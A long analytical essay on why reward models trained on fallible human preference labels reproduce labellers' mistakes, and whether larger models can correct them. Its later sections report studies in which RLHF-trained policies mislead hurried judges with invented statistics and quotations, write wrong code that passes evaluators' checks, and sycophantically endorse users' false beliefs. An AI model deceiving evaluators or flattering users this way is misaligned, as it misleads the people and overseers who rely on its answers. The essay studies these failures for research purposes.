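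The same thing can happen when a developer merges datasets. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, labellers judged some pairs by how helpful the answers were and others by how harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each part and one on both, then tested them on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher for 52% of these prompts, the model trained on harmlessness for 4%, and the combined model for 25%. The combined model was almost as accurate on helpfulness as the model trained only on helpfulness, at 68% against 73%. Labellers followed a sensible instruction for each comparison in the merged data, but the reward model wasn't told which instruction applied.

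One proposed remedy is to learn a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. One version of this model preferred the harmful answer 32% of the time when it ranked answers by their average score and 13% when it ranked them by the low end of their range, with the same accuracy on helpfulness. The method detects disagreement among labellers, much as an ensemble detects disagreement among reward models. It would not detect a mistake that nearly all labellers make, because their choices would be consistent.

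These losses count as label error under the earlier definitions because they make the population-optimal reward differ from the intended one. They can arise even when no labeller makes a mistake, because the labels don't record who made each choice, why, or how much it mattered to them. Under Borda count, labellers may also have a reason to misreport their preferences, for example by ranking the strongest rival of their favourite answer last.

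### Where the premises fail

The most important limit on real labels is often coverage, because the log-odds result applies only to pairs that labellers compare. Pukdee and colleagues measure a dataset's connectivity, which is how well its comparisons determine the scores on a given kind of test question. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on general instructions, with another reward model supplying the correct answers. The two datasets that focus on safety had the lowest connectivity and gave accuracies of 74% and 75%, while the other two gave 78% and 82%. The dataset with the highest connectivity came second in accuracy, so coverage doesn't fully explain the differences.

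Developers also change the labelling process by hiring new labellers, rewriting guidelines and choosing different pairs to compare. Each change can alter the population-optimal reward, which helps a developer who can find better judges. The argument only rules out improvement from collecting more of the same labels.

In practice, developers often add a penalty on large scores to the loss or stop training early. Both shrink the wrong answer's lead of 0.405, but neither by itself puts the correct answer ahead, and a weaker KL penalty during policy training can restore the lead's original effect.

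A network with unlimited flexibility and data can fit each pair separately, so what it learns about one question never affects another. A real reward model lacks this flexibility and has to apply what it learned from some comparisons to others. It also usually starts as a language model that may already encode which answer is true. If most of the labels reward accuracy, that prior information could lead it to score the correct answer higher even on questions where most labellers choose the wrong one.

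## Whether larger models can see past mistaken labels

A pretrained reward model must tell mistaken choices from sincere preferences to rank the correct answer first when most of its labels favour a wrong one. It can't do this from the labels alone, because a labeller who picks an agreeable falsehood may have wanted the truth and made a mistake, or may have wanted agreement.

### Choices alone don't separate preferences from mistakes

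Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, analysed a general form of this problem. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Any pair for which p(R) = π can explain the person's behaviour π. Their first theorem is that every possible reward function belongs to such a pair, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever the reward. More observation can't help, because they already assume an observer who predicts the person perfectly.

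Preference labels have the same ambiguity. Suppose the labellers' log odds of choosing one answer over another equal its intended lead plus a bias. Even unlimited labels determine only the sum. If 60% of labellers choose the agreeable answer, the sum is about 0.4. That could be an intended lead of 0.4 with no bias, or an intended lead of −2.2 with a bias of 2.6, in which case the agreeable answer is much worse.

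The usual remedy for this kind of ambiguity is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and they argue that three absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and would behave this way whatever the reward.
- The person wants exactly what they do and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
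- The person wants the opposite of what they do and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A realistic account of someone's goals and biases needs a longer program, and reversing both the goals and the planner in that account gives another program of similar length with the opposite reward. The argument depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since one could design a language in which the right answer is short. The paper calls its main propositions semi-formal for this reason.

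Standard reward model training assumes something close to the second absurd explanation. It sets the bias to zero and treats the labellers' log odds as the reward. Zero bias is also the simplest assumption, so a general preference for simplicity favours this mistaken reading of the labels.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a mistake, and that observation can't supply them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the two, adds that data never change the relative probability of two theories that make the same predictions. Defining the intended reward by what informed people would choose is one such normative assumption. Under it, comparisons by informed judges can solve the problem, but more comparisons by the original labellers still wouldn't help.

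Paul Christiano, a co-author of a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, makes a similar argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asks it for any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He considers even this problem wide open. A perfect model of a person's behaviour only lets a system imitate that person. To do better, the system needs a model of the person's mistakes, and Christiano doubts that writing one is any easier than modelling human behaviour completely. He accepts that a simple model of mistakes can work in narrow domains, such as driving between two points, but doubts it would work for designing a city.

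### Models that predict the judge

Greater capability may also make the problem worse. Under ordinary human supervision, a superhuman model may learn to output what a person would say instead of its own best prediction, a failure called the human simulator. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) attributes this worry to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu.

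A large reward model could learn to rank answers by accuracy or by what a labeller would pick. On questions that labellers can check, the two rules give the same ranking, so neither has a lower loss. On questions that labellers can't check, such as whether two drugs are safe together, the rule that predicts the labeller's choice has the lower loss. A larger network may have learned more pharmacology, but it may also have learned more about how people respond to a confident tone.

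### What pretraining contributes

Pretraining may help larger models see past mistaken labels. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI argue that a strong pretrained model may already represent the concept the labels are meant to teach. The labels then only have to indicate which concept to use, and flawed labels may be good enough for that.

They tested this by putting a small language model in the place of the fallible human. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to set a ceiling. Their main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

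gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is 60% accurate and the ceiling is 80%, a student at 70% recovers half the gap.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. Students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language benchmarks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. Adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels, raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. On chess puzzles, however, larger students recovered less of the gap from a given supervisor.

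In reward modelling, students typically recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, on the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Recovery improved when the researchers first fine-tuned the student on the text of the answers without any preference labels. It reached 30–40% when they also stopped training at the point where accuracy on correct labels peaked, but a developer without correct labels can't use that stopping rule.

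In the reward modelling test, the "correct" labels were people's own choices. The students were therefore recovering human preferences despite a small model's mistakes, and the test can't show whether a model would see past mistakes in the preferences themselves. The researchers also measured only the reward models' accuracy and did not optimize a policy against them.

### Which mistakes students copy

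Students copied many of their supervisors' mistakes. In all three settings, they consistently agreed with the supervisor, and their rate of agreement was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. But larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to fit those errors.

Suppose a supervisor answers 70% of two-choice questions correctly, and a student agrees with 95% of the supervisor's correct answers and 70% of its wrong ones. The student is right on 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 75.5% of questions. It gains 5.5 points despite repeating most of the supervisor's mistakes, because it disagrees with the supervisor much more often when the supervisor is wrong.

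The advantage can disappear with more training. On the reward modelling task, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the labels once. Burns and colleagues accept that with infinite data, a student that fits the weak labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly and perform no better. This agrees with the argument that a perfectly trained reward model reproduces biased labels.

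They also tested how the kind of mistake matters, using simple classifiers built on a language model's internal features for a set of science questions. When the supervisor used only some of the student's features, so that the student could copy it exactly, the student barely improved on it. When they instead flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, the student was far more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that the student could copy. The student roughly matched the accuracy this supervisor had before the flips, so it removed the random mistakes and kept the systematic ones.

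An extreme test made it trivial for the student to copy the supervisor by adding a sentence to every prompt that gave the supervisor's verdict and asked for the student's view. Average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and with the confidence term it fell from about 80% to about 5%. A user who states a false belief in a prompt may give a reward model a similar cue if labellers tend to favour answers that agree with the user.

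### Disagreement with the teacher

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a relation between a student's gain and its disagreement with its teacher. Measure the distance between two scoring functions by their average squared difference. Then

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

The proof treats functions as points, and training moves the student to the point closest to the teacher among all the functions it can learn. If those functions include the truth and form a convex set, meaning that the set contains every weighted average of any two of its members, then the angle at the student between the truth and the teacher is at least 90 degrees. The inequality then follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

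Suppose the truth is X and the teacher's score is X + 0.5S. S measures confident tone, is independent of X, and has mean 0 and variance 1. The teacher's mean squared error is then 0.25. A student that can only use X learns exactly X, so its error is zero and its disagreement with the teacher is 0.25. A student that can use both X and S copies the teacher exactly, so its error is also 0.25. In this theorem, the student benefits because it can't express the teacher's mistake, and a more flexible student can lose that benefit.

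When the researchers had the better model teach the worse one, the disagreement between them matched the accuracy that the student lost. A larger student can show a similar pattern. When pretraining data were scarce, an eight-layer network learned worse features than a two-layer one, and the results looked like those from a better model teaching a worse one. The theorem also covers only numerical predictions under squared loss. Reward models use a logistic loss on choices, for which Charikar and colleagues offer no proof.

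One suggested rule for choosing among students trained by different teachers is to subtract each student's disagreement with its teacher from the teacher's error, then choose the student with the smallest result. This worked well on a dataset of molecular properties, but it requires knowing the teacher's true error. A developer who suspects that labellers share a bias usually doesn't know how large their error is.

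In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to predict, before training, how much a student model would gain. They measured how much two models agree beyond what their accuracies would produce. Across 12 pairs of supervisor and student on 15 language tasks, students gained less on tasks where they agreed more with their supervisors by this measure, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this reflects differences in accuracy, and the correlation weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap.

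The students began at 75.1% accuracy and reached 82.5% after training on labels from supervisors that averaged 79.2%. Students trained on correct labels reached 86.3%. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the student trained on correct labels got right, the weakly supervised student was right 71.9% of the time, so its prior knowledge evidently overrode many wrong labels. On questions that the supervisor got right and the student trained on correct labels got wrong, the weakly supervised student was right 42.2% of the time, so it also learned new things from the labels.

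Goel and colleagues also compared 130 language models and found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If this trend continues, a reward model may share its AI labellers' errors from the start. The researchers didn't measure how closely models' mistakes match those of human labellers, which matters more for reward models trained on human choices.

### Moving to different preferences

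A reward model that has avoided learning its supervisor's mistakes should also do well on comparisons from other sources. Le, Cao and colleagues tested this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (May 2026), using six public preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained a small supervisor reward model (1 billion parameters in the Llama family, 1.7 billion in the Qwen family) on half of one dataset, used it to label the other half, and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on those labels. They tested both models on the same dataset and on the two others in its category.

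The table gives their results in percentage points of accuracy, averaged over all 12 combinations of dataset and model family. Their own method, ANCHOR, adds a penalty that keeps the student's internal representations close to what they were before training.

| Student's training | Gain over supervisor, same dataset | Gain over supervisor, other datasets | Gap to ceiling, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
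| Weak labels only | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| Weak labels with ANCHOR | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.5 |

The paper stresses that success on the original dataset can hide poor transfer. Individual results vary widely. Among students trained on weak labels alone, one Qwen student did 3.1 points worse than its supervisor on the original dataset. But these students beat their supervisors in 22 of 24 tests on other datasets, and by a larger average margin than on the original one.

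Le and colleagues attribute 1.15 points of the 6.4-point gap to the weak labels. With ANCHOR, they attribute 0.23 points of the gap to them. About 5.2 points remain with the datasets' own labels. Most of the loss comes from applying one dataset's preferences to another, and better supervision on the first dataset wouldn't remove that part.

The supervisors also made few errors for the students to see past. Judging by the recovery figures, they were on average only about 2 points less accurate than 8-billion-parameter models trained on the original labels. Like the OpenAI experiment, the study treated each dataset's labels as correct, so a bias common to all six datasets would have raised the scores of any student that learned it.

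ANCHOR's results still support the view that pretraining supplies useful knowledge. In a more detailed comparison on one dataset, stopping training early and limiting how far the parameters could move also worked better than plain training. All these methods restrict how closely the student adapts to its labels. The strongest ANCHOR penalty tested worked worse than weaker ones, probably because the student learned too little from the labels.

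### When prior knowledge outweighs the labels

The argument that a reward model reproduces its labels' bias assumes unlimited labels, but the optimistic results rely on limited data. With limited data, a pretrained model's starting point, or prior, still affects its scores and is the source of the correction. Fitting the labels more closely weakens that correction. Charikar and colleagues also drop the assumption that the model can represent any scoring function, and Burns and colleagues use a confidence term that makes the loss depend on more than the labels.

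A simplified calculation shows how much data it takes to outweigh the prior. Suppose training works like Bayesian updating, which is only roughly true, and the reward model must settle on one of the two rules above, accuracy or the labellers' verdict. The rules disagree on 1% of comparisons, and in those the labellers pick the less accurate answer 60% of the time. The verdict rule predicts this 60%, while the accuracy rule predicts 40%, so each disputed comparison shifts the evidence towards the verdict rule by an average of 0.2 × log 1.5, or 0.081 nats. If pretraining favours accuracy by 10 nats (odds of about 22,000 to 1), cancelling that advantage takes about 123 disputed comparisons, or about 12,300 comparisons in total. After 1,000 comparisons the accuracy rule is still far ahead, but after 100,000 the verdict rule leads by about 71 nats.

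The calculation assumes that one rule explains all the mistakes. This is roughly true when labellers favour agreement, length or a confident tone, since every disputed comparison then supports the same simple pattern. But mistakes may instead be scattered, such as separate misconceptions about particular drugs. The model then learns little about one drug from labels about another. On new questions it still relies mostly on its prior, so a larger model with more knowledge can be right where its labellers would have been wrong. I expect scale to correct scattered mistakes much better than mistakes that follow one rule.

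Pretraining can also favour the labellers' mistake. If a misconception is common in the pretraining text, the model may start with it, and a larger model may reproduce it more faithfully. Prior knowledge helps most when the correct answer is well documented but the labellers lacked the time or training to find it. Human text also contains many judgements about which choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree when they judge one another irrational, so pretraining might supply some of the normative assumptions that can't be inferred from choices alone. This is consistent with their theorem, because the information comes from outside the observed choices.

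Burns and colleagues warn that their results may understate the problem of imitation. They didn't pretrain their students to predict weak models, but language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so human judgements may be much easier for them to imitate than a small model's errors. The finding that larger students copy fewer mistakes may therefore not carry over to human labellers.

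Even when a model learns to correct mistakes in its labels, a developer who chooses models by how well they match held-out labels may choose a version without the correction. On the language benchmarks, stopping training when accuracy on the weak labels peaked recovered about 10 percentage points less of the gap than stopping when true accuracy peaked.

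## What studies with real human labels show

Held-out labels from the original labellers can't show whether those labellers were right. To tell learning error from label error, a researcher has to optimize a policy against the reward model and then judge its answers in two ways. First, people like the original labellers compare the answers under the same instructions and time limits, which estimates the population-optimal reward. Second, the researcher checks the same answers against known facts, or asks judges with more time or expertise, which gives the best available estimate of the intended reward.

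| Fresh labels from the same kind of labeller | Outside standard | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Approval falls | Quality falls | Learning error, possibly with label error as well |
| Approval rises | Quality stays flat or falls | Label error |
| Approval rises | Quality rises | Neither error has done much damage yet |
| Approval falls | Quality rises | The reward model departs from its labels in a helpful direction |

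*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stress during annotation may change what people choose, and may shift everyone working under the same conditions in the same direction. Suppose rested labellers choose a measured reply over an instantly reassuring one 60% of the time, strained labellers do so 30% of the time, and each group supplies half of the labels. The measured reply then wins only 45% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score it lower, however many labels the developer collects. New labels from the same workforce would repeat the mistake, but labels from rested people would expose it. This is still a hypothesis, as the paper proposes an audit and five testable predictions but reports no experiment.

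### The same labellers, asked again

The clearest evidence of learning error with real labels comes from Stiennon and colleagues. As they optimized summaries more heavily against a reward model, its predicted scores kept rising while labellers' approval fell. The same kind of labellers had made the choices that trained the reward model, so if it had copied their preferences exactly, heavier optimization should not have produced summaries they liked much less.

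Label error is a weaker explanation for the overoptimization in Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, because their labellers agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. In an earlier project on training from human feedback, the labellers often disagreed with the researchers and preferred summaries that copied sentences from the source. The resulting policy copied heavily, and its summaries were good by the labellers' standard but fairly poor by the researchers', which is label error by the two-standard test. Stiennon and colleagues responded by supervising their labellers closely. They also used much larger models, so the improvement in their results can't all be credited to better labels.

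"Learning to summarize from human feedback" tested seven reward models, ranging from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out labels by about 1.1%, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8%. If these are percentage points, going from the smallest model to the largest added about 11 points, and going from the least data to the most added about 3.

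A 6.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all the data was nearly as accurate as a single human labeller. On news articles, which it had not seen in training, it matched labellers' choices 66.5% of the time, while two labellers matched each other 66.9% of the time. A model that always picks the majority's choice can do better than a second labeller, and how much better depends on how opinion splits. If every pair had the same split, 66.9% agreement would imply a split of 79 to 21, and such a model would score 79%. If labellers were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, it would score only 66.9%. The reward model's accuracy may therefore have had room to improve by anywhere from almost nothing to about 12 points.

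The reward models also agreed with labellers less often on optimized summaries. When both summaries came from policies already trained with human feedback, the agreement rate was 62%. Two such summaries may be close in quality, so the lower rate doesn't prove that the reward models were outside their training range. The reward models still did better than ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, which agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from the initial policies and about 50% on summaries from the optimized ones.

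Even in this carefully run project, length may have caused labellers' approval to diverge from the quality of the summaries. The optimized policies wrote longer summaries. After the researchers controlled for length, the share of the larger policy's summaries that labellers preferred to the human-written ones fell by about 5 points, to about 65%. Whether the extra length was a fault depends on how one weighs completeness against brevity, and collecting more labels from the same people can't settle that.

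### Approval without correctness

Labellers can easily check a summary against a short post, but on harder tasks they may approve an answer because they can't find the mistake. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks where they could determine correctness without relying on hurried judges. In one, models answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), for which several people without time limits had established the right answers. In the other, models wrote programs, which counted as correct if they passed a full set of tests, on average 34 per problem.

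The researchers trained policies of about 7 billion parameters with PPO. For the questions, they used two reward models. One learned from evaluators who judged answers and arguments with no time limit. The other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users write a prompt, see answers from two models and choose the better one. For programming, there were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because their evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own.

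The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the policy's answers, from before and after training, to 250 questions per task. The readers had three minutes for each answer and the programmers had ten, and they earned more for correct judgements. They did not know which policy had written an answer. After training, correctness had barely improved in any of the three settings, but approval had risen.

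| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, unhurried evaluators' labels | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena labels | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it answered correctly can't explain the increase. In the first row, the judges ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

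The optimized policies defended wrong answers with invented statistics and quotations, or with consistent arguments where the initial policy had contradicted itself. Their incorrect programs were harder to read than the initial policy's and more often passed the evaluators' own tests. In one example, the optimized program passed 26.8% of the full tests and the initial one passed 58.3%, but only the optimized program passed the evaluator's own tests.

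The rises in approval on questions are modest for a sample of 250. If the judgements were independent, the standard error of a difference between two approval rates would be about 4.5 points. The increases in approved wrong answers are larger, and individual judges' results support them, with 71% to 90% of judges making more errors on the optimized answers in each setting. The judges didn't spend less time on those answers either. The readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and the programmers took slightly longer over the optimized programs.

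Some of the added errors were rejections of correct answers. If correctness stayed constant, the first row implies that about 5 in every 100 answers were correct ones that judges had previously accepted but now rejected. The optimized policy's answers were therefore harder to judge in general, as well as more persuasive when wrong.

These results show that time-limited approval can rise without any gain in correctness, but the type of error in the reward varies. The programming reward was a fixed imitation of how people check programs, not a learned model, so it had no learning error. Its flaw was the checking method itself, which resembles label error. The Chatbot Arena reward model was trained on the preferences of ordinary users, who are unlikely to verify a long passage, so label error is plausible there too, though the model may also have wrongly predicted what those users would like.

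The remaining reward model learned from evaluators who could take their time, so its labels should have been better than the hurried judges' verdicts. It still failed to improve correctness, perhaps because it couldn't check long passages. That would be a learning error, which a larger reward model might reduce. New judgements from unhurried evaluators would help settle this. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the policy directly for correctness, correctness improved and wrong answers misled people far less often, so the policies were capable of doing better.

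### Agreement with the user

Wen and colleagues' judges had no stake in the answers, but a user who states a belief may want to hear that it is right. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. They also found that answers matching the user's views were more likely to be preferred in existing human preference data. Both people and reward models preferred well-written sycophantic answers to correct ones a non-negligible share of the time, and optimizing against reward models sometimes made answers less truthful.

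The human half of this result is direct evidence of label error because it compares people's choices with the facts, without a reward model. It doesn't establish that every sycophantic reward model got its bias from people. Sharma and colleagues say only that human judgements probably partly cause sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues, whose theorems relate labellers' biases to the behaviour of the optimized policy, also measured how often reward models reward agreement with a user's false belief. They added the belief to factual questions, either as a hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer or as an objection to the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On about 30–40% of prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher average score. The share was similar across benchmarks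 and types of reward model, and slightly higher when the user objected.

This count includes prompts where endorsing answers lead only slightly. The researchers also instructed a model to write endorsing or correcting answers, which may differ from those it would give without that instruction. The measurement can't separate the two errors, because it compares reward models with facts and no fresh labellers judged the same answers. If people would have chosen the corrections, the reward models made a learning error.

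The reward models' scores predicted the effect of optimization. Shapira and colleagues used answers from one language model to divide the prompts by whether the reward models favoured endorsing users' mistakes, then ran best-of-n with another language model. Larger n produced more endorsement on the prompts where the reward favoured it and less on the others. A policy trained with PPO also endorsed users' mistakes more often than the version trained only on example answers.

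But training on example answers may also contribute to sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured sycophancy in 13 versions of models from five families, covering every available stage from pretraining to release. The tendency to give up a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent before post-training and present in every post-trained version. Post-training includes both imitating example answers and optimizing for preferences, so preference labels are not the only possible cause.

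Yao and colleagues also found that when the objection named an alternative answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Shapira and colleagues had argued that confidence in the right answer protects a policy from amplification. Both can be true if the objection itself removes that confidence, because the formula from Shapira and colleagues depends on how likely the initial policy is to endorse the mistake after reading the objection. A policy that was confident before the objection may then have little protection.

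In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it flattered and agreed with users too readily. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' ratings of answers, and according to Shapira and colleagues, it blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. The users were rating answers to their own prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the strongest bias towards agreement. A user can sincerely rate a flattering answer highly and still be worse off for it. But OpenAI's explanation of one update isn't enough to separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, and it doesn't compare reward models of different sizes.

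### Conflicts with a fresh majority

Other studies compare reward models with new human judgements but have no independent measure of quality. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined whether reward models overvalue five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that each pair differed mainly in one feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority vote with the choices of four reward models. On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but about 13% for lists.

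Most of the evidence suggests learning error. The judges for four of the five features were ordinary crowdworkers with no special information, so they are closer to fresh labellers than to better-informed judges. On average, their choices correlated slightly negatively with the five features (−0.12), while the reward models' choices correlated clearly positively (+0.36). The original training labels showed some of the same tendencies, but more weakly. When only one of two answers used jargon, the labellers had chosen it 54.4% of the time, and when only one used lists, 65.5% of the time.

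Answers with jargon may have won some of those comparisons because they were also more expert. A reward model trained on examples where the two occur together can learn to reward the jargon. It could learn the difference from the right comparisons, so this is a learning error caused by poor coverage. A larger network trained on the same comparisons might not correct it, since the data contain little evidence about jargon without expertise.

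The 39.4% also includes noise in the test. If 60% of people prefer one answer, a majority of three picks the other answer 35% of the time, so even a reward model that always chose the more popular answer would often conflict with the vote. Part of the conflict may come from differences between the crowdworkers and the people or systems that labelled the several datasets used for training.

People chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models did so at a similar or slightly lower rate. Language models used as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. Deciding whether the people's choices were themselves mistaken requires another standard, as the researchers' attempt to fix the biases shows. They added training pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature always lost. Conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, but on flattery it rose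 from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models had already favoured flattery less than people did and the new pairs moved them further away. That change was an error measured against the human majority, but it may have been an improvement measured against informed people who dislike flattery.

### Removing one bias can move it elsewhere

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that such fixes also need testing on the optimized policy. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy against an 8-billion-parameter reward model and, in some runs, subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They repeated each version with four random seeds. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy became more confident in its wording and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change.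 Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their initial levels.

The reward model presumably valued several features that tend to occur together, and once length was penalized, the policy shifted to another of them. Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish between removing a bias, moving the optimization pressure to another feature, and overcorrecting. All three can produce the same scores, even if the testers know the true reward of every answer in the set, because optimization may favour answers that the set barely covers. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for reducing reward model biases and found none that reported the evidence needed to rule out moved pressure and overcorrection.

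They propose optimizing against the corrected reward from at least two different starting policies, then measuring length, confidence, agreement and correctness together. This is the part of the two-standard test that uses an outside standard, with more measurements. It also applies to a larger reward model that scores better on a test for one known bias, since the model could still rely more on something the test doesn't measure.

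### Labellers who disagree with themselves

Value judgments are harder to check against an outside standard than factual ones. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many recorded preferences aren't stable opinions. They compared ratings that the same person gave to nearly identical material on a 100-point scale. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in about 20% of pairs in one dataset and about 36% in another. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, with scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another rated the harmfulness of instructions for overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems as 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

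Erratic ratings of a greeting are close to random label noise, which averages out with enough labels. Ghafouri and colleagues also found a systematic difference that more labels would not remove. In the dataset on harmful prompts, less consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A reward model trained on everyone's ratings would learn a more permissive standard than one trained on the consistent annotators' ratings.

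This counts as label error only if the consistent annotators are closer to the intended reward. Consistency is weak evidence of that, since someone can be consistently wrong. The way the researchers measured consistency may also explain part of the pattern. An annotator who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to differ by 15 points, so they will look both strict and consistent. A panel of experts judging the same prompts without time pressure would be a better outside standard.

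The paper's comparison of differently worded prompts also used only seven pairs of prompts, though 100 people rated them. The researchers found almost no relationship between annotators' inconsistency and their demographic, ideological or psychological traits, so developers can't easily screen out inconsistent annotators. The researchers leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would produce better reward models.

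### Does a known bias shrink as the reward model grows?

Some biases shrink as reward models grow, at least in tests on fixed answers. In Stiennon and colleagues' test with small human edits, the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved summary higher 79.4% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter model 82.8%, compared with 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people described in a summary, the smaller model scored the original higher in 92.9% of cases and the larger one in 97.2%. People can see these mistakes, so the labels already favored the better summaries, and the larger model followed the labels more closely. Labellers also judged the policies trained at the larger size to be better, but the policy and the reward model grew together, so this doesn't separate their effects.

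*WorldPM* (2025) covers a wider range, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, with about 15 million preference labels from public forums. Its results differ by type of test:

- The ability to identify deceptive features of answers improved steadily with both size and data.
- Performance on questions with well-defined factual answers improved mainly in the larger models.
- Performance on subjective preferences, taken from a limited number of people or AI systems, showed no trend with size.

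The first two results are encouraging because the standard is at least partly independent of forum users' votes. These trends don't show whether larger pretrained models know more about which answers are true, as the earlier argument about prior knowledge predicts, or just copy voters who mostly reward accuracy. The flat third trend is expected if a few people's tastes differ from those of forum users, since copying one group more closely needn't improve predictions of the other. *WorldPM* also reports that starting from its forum-trained models improved later training on human preference datasets of 7,000 to 800,000 examples, with gains above 5% on many tests.

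Sycophantic agreement with users, by contrast, tends to increase with model scale, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's summary of a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues that used tests written by language models. Shapira and colleagues cite two later papers that report the same trend. But these results are for the models that answer the user, and a larger policy may simply be better at working out what the user believes. They don't show whether a larger reward model favors agreement more. Bharadwaj and colleagues used four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, but their main results average the four together, so they don't answer the question either.

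None of these studies varied the size of a reward model, optimized a policy against each version, and checked the resulting answers against facts or better-informed judges. Wen and colleagues checked optimized answers against an outside standard but didn't compare reward model sizes. The studies that compared sizes mostly measured accuracy on existing answers. The gold-model experiments compared sizes and checked optimized answers, but their labels were correct by definition.

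The missing experiment could repeat Wen and colleagues' reading task with, say, six reward models of different sizes trained on the same Chatbot Arena labels. Detecting a 5-point difference in approval between two sizes, with a margin of two standard errors, would take about 800 judgements per size. At three minutes each, that is only 40 hours of judges' time per size, or 240 hours in total. Measuring correctness would take no judges, because the dataset already records the right answers, and would be enough to show whether a larger reward model trained on the same fallible choices makes the policy more accurate.
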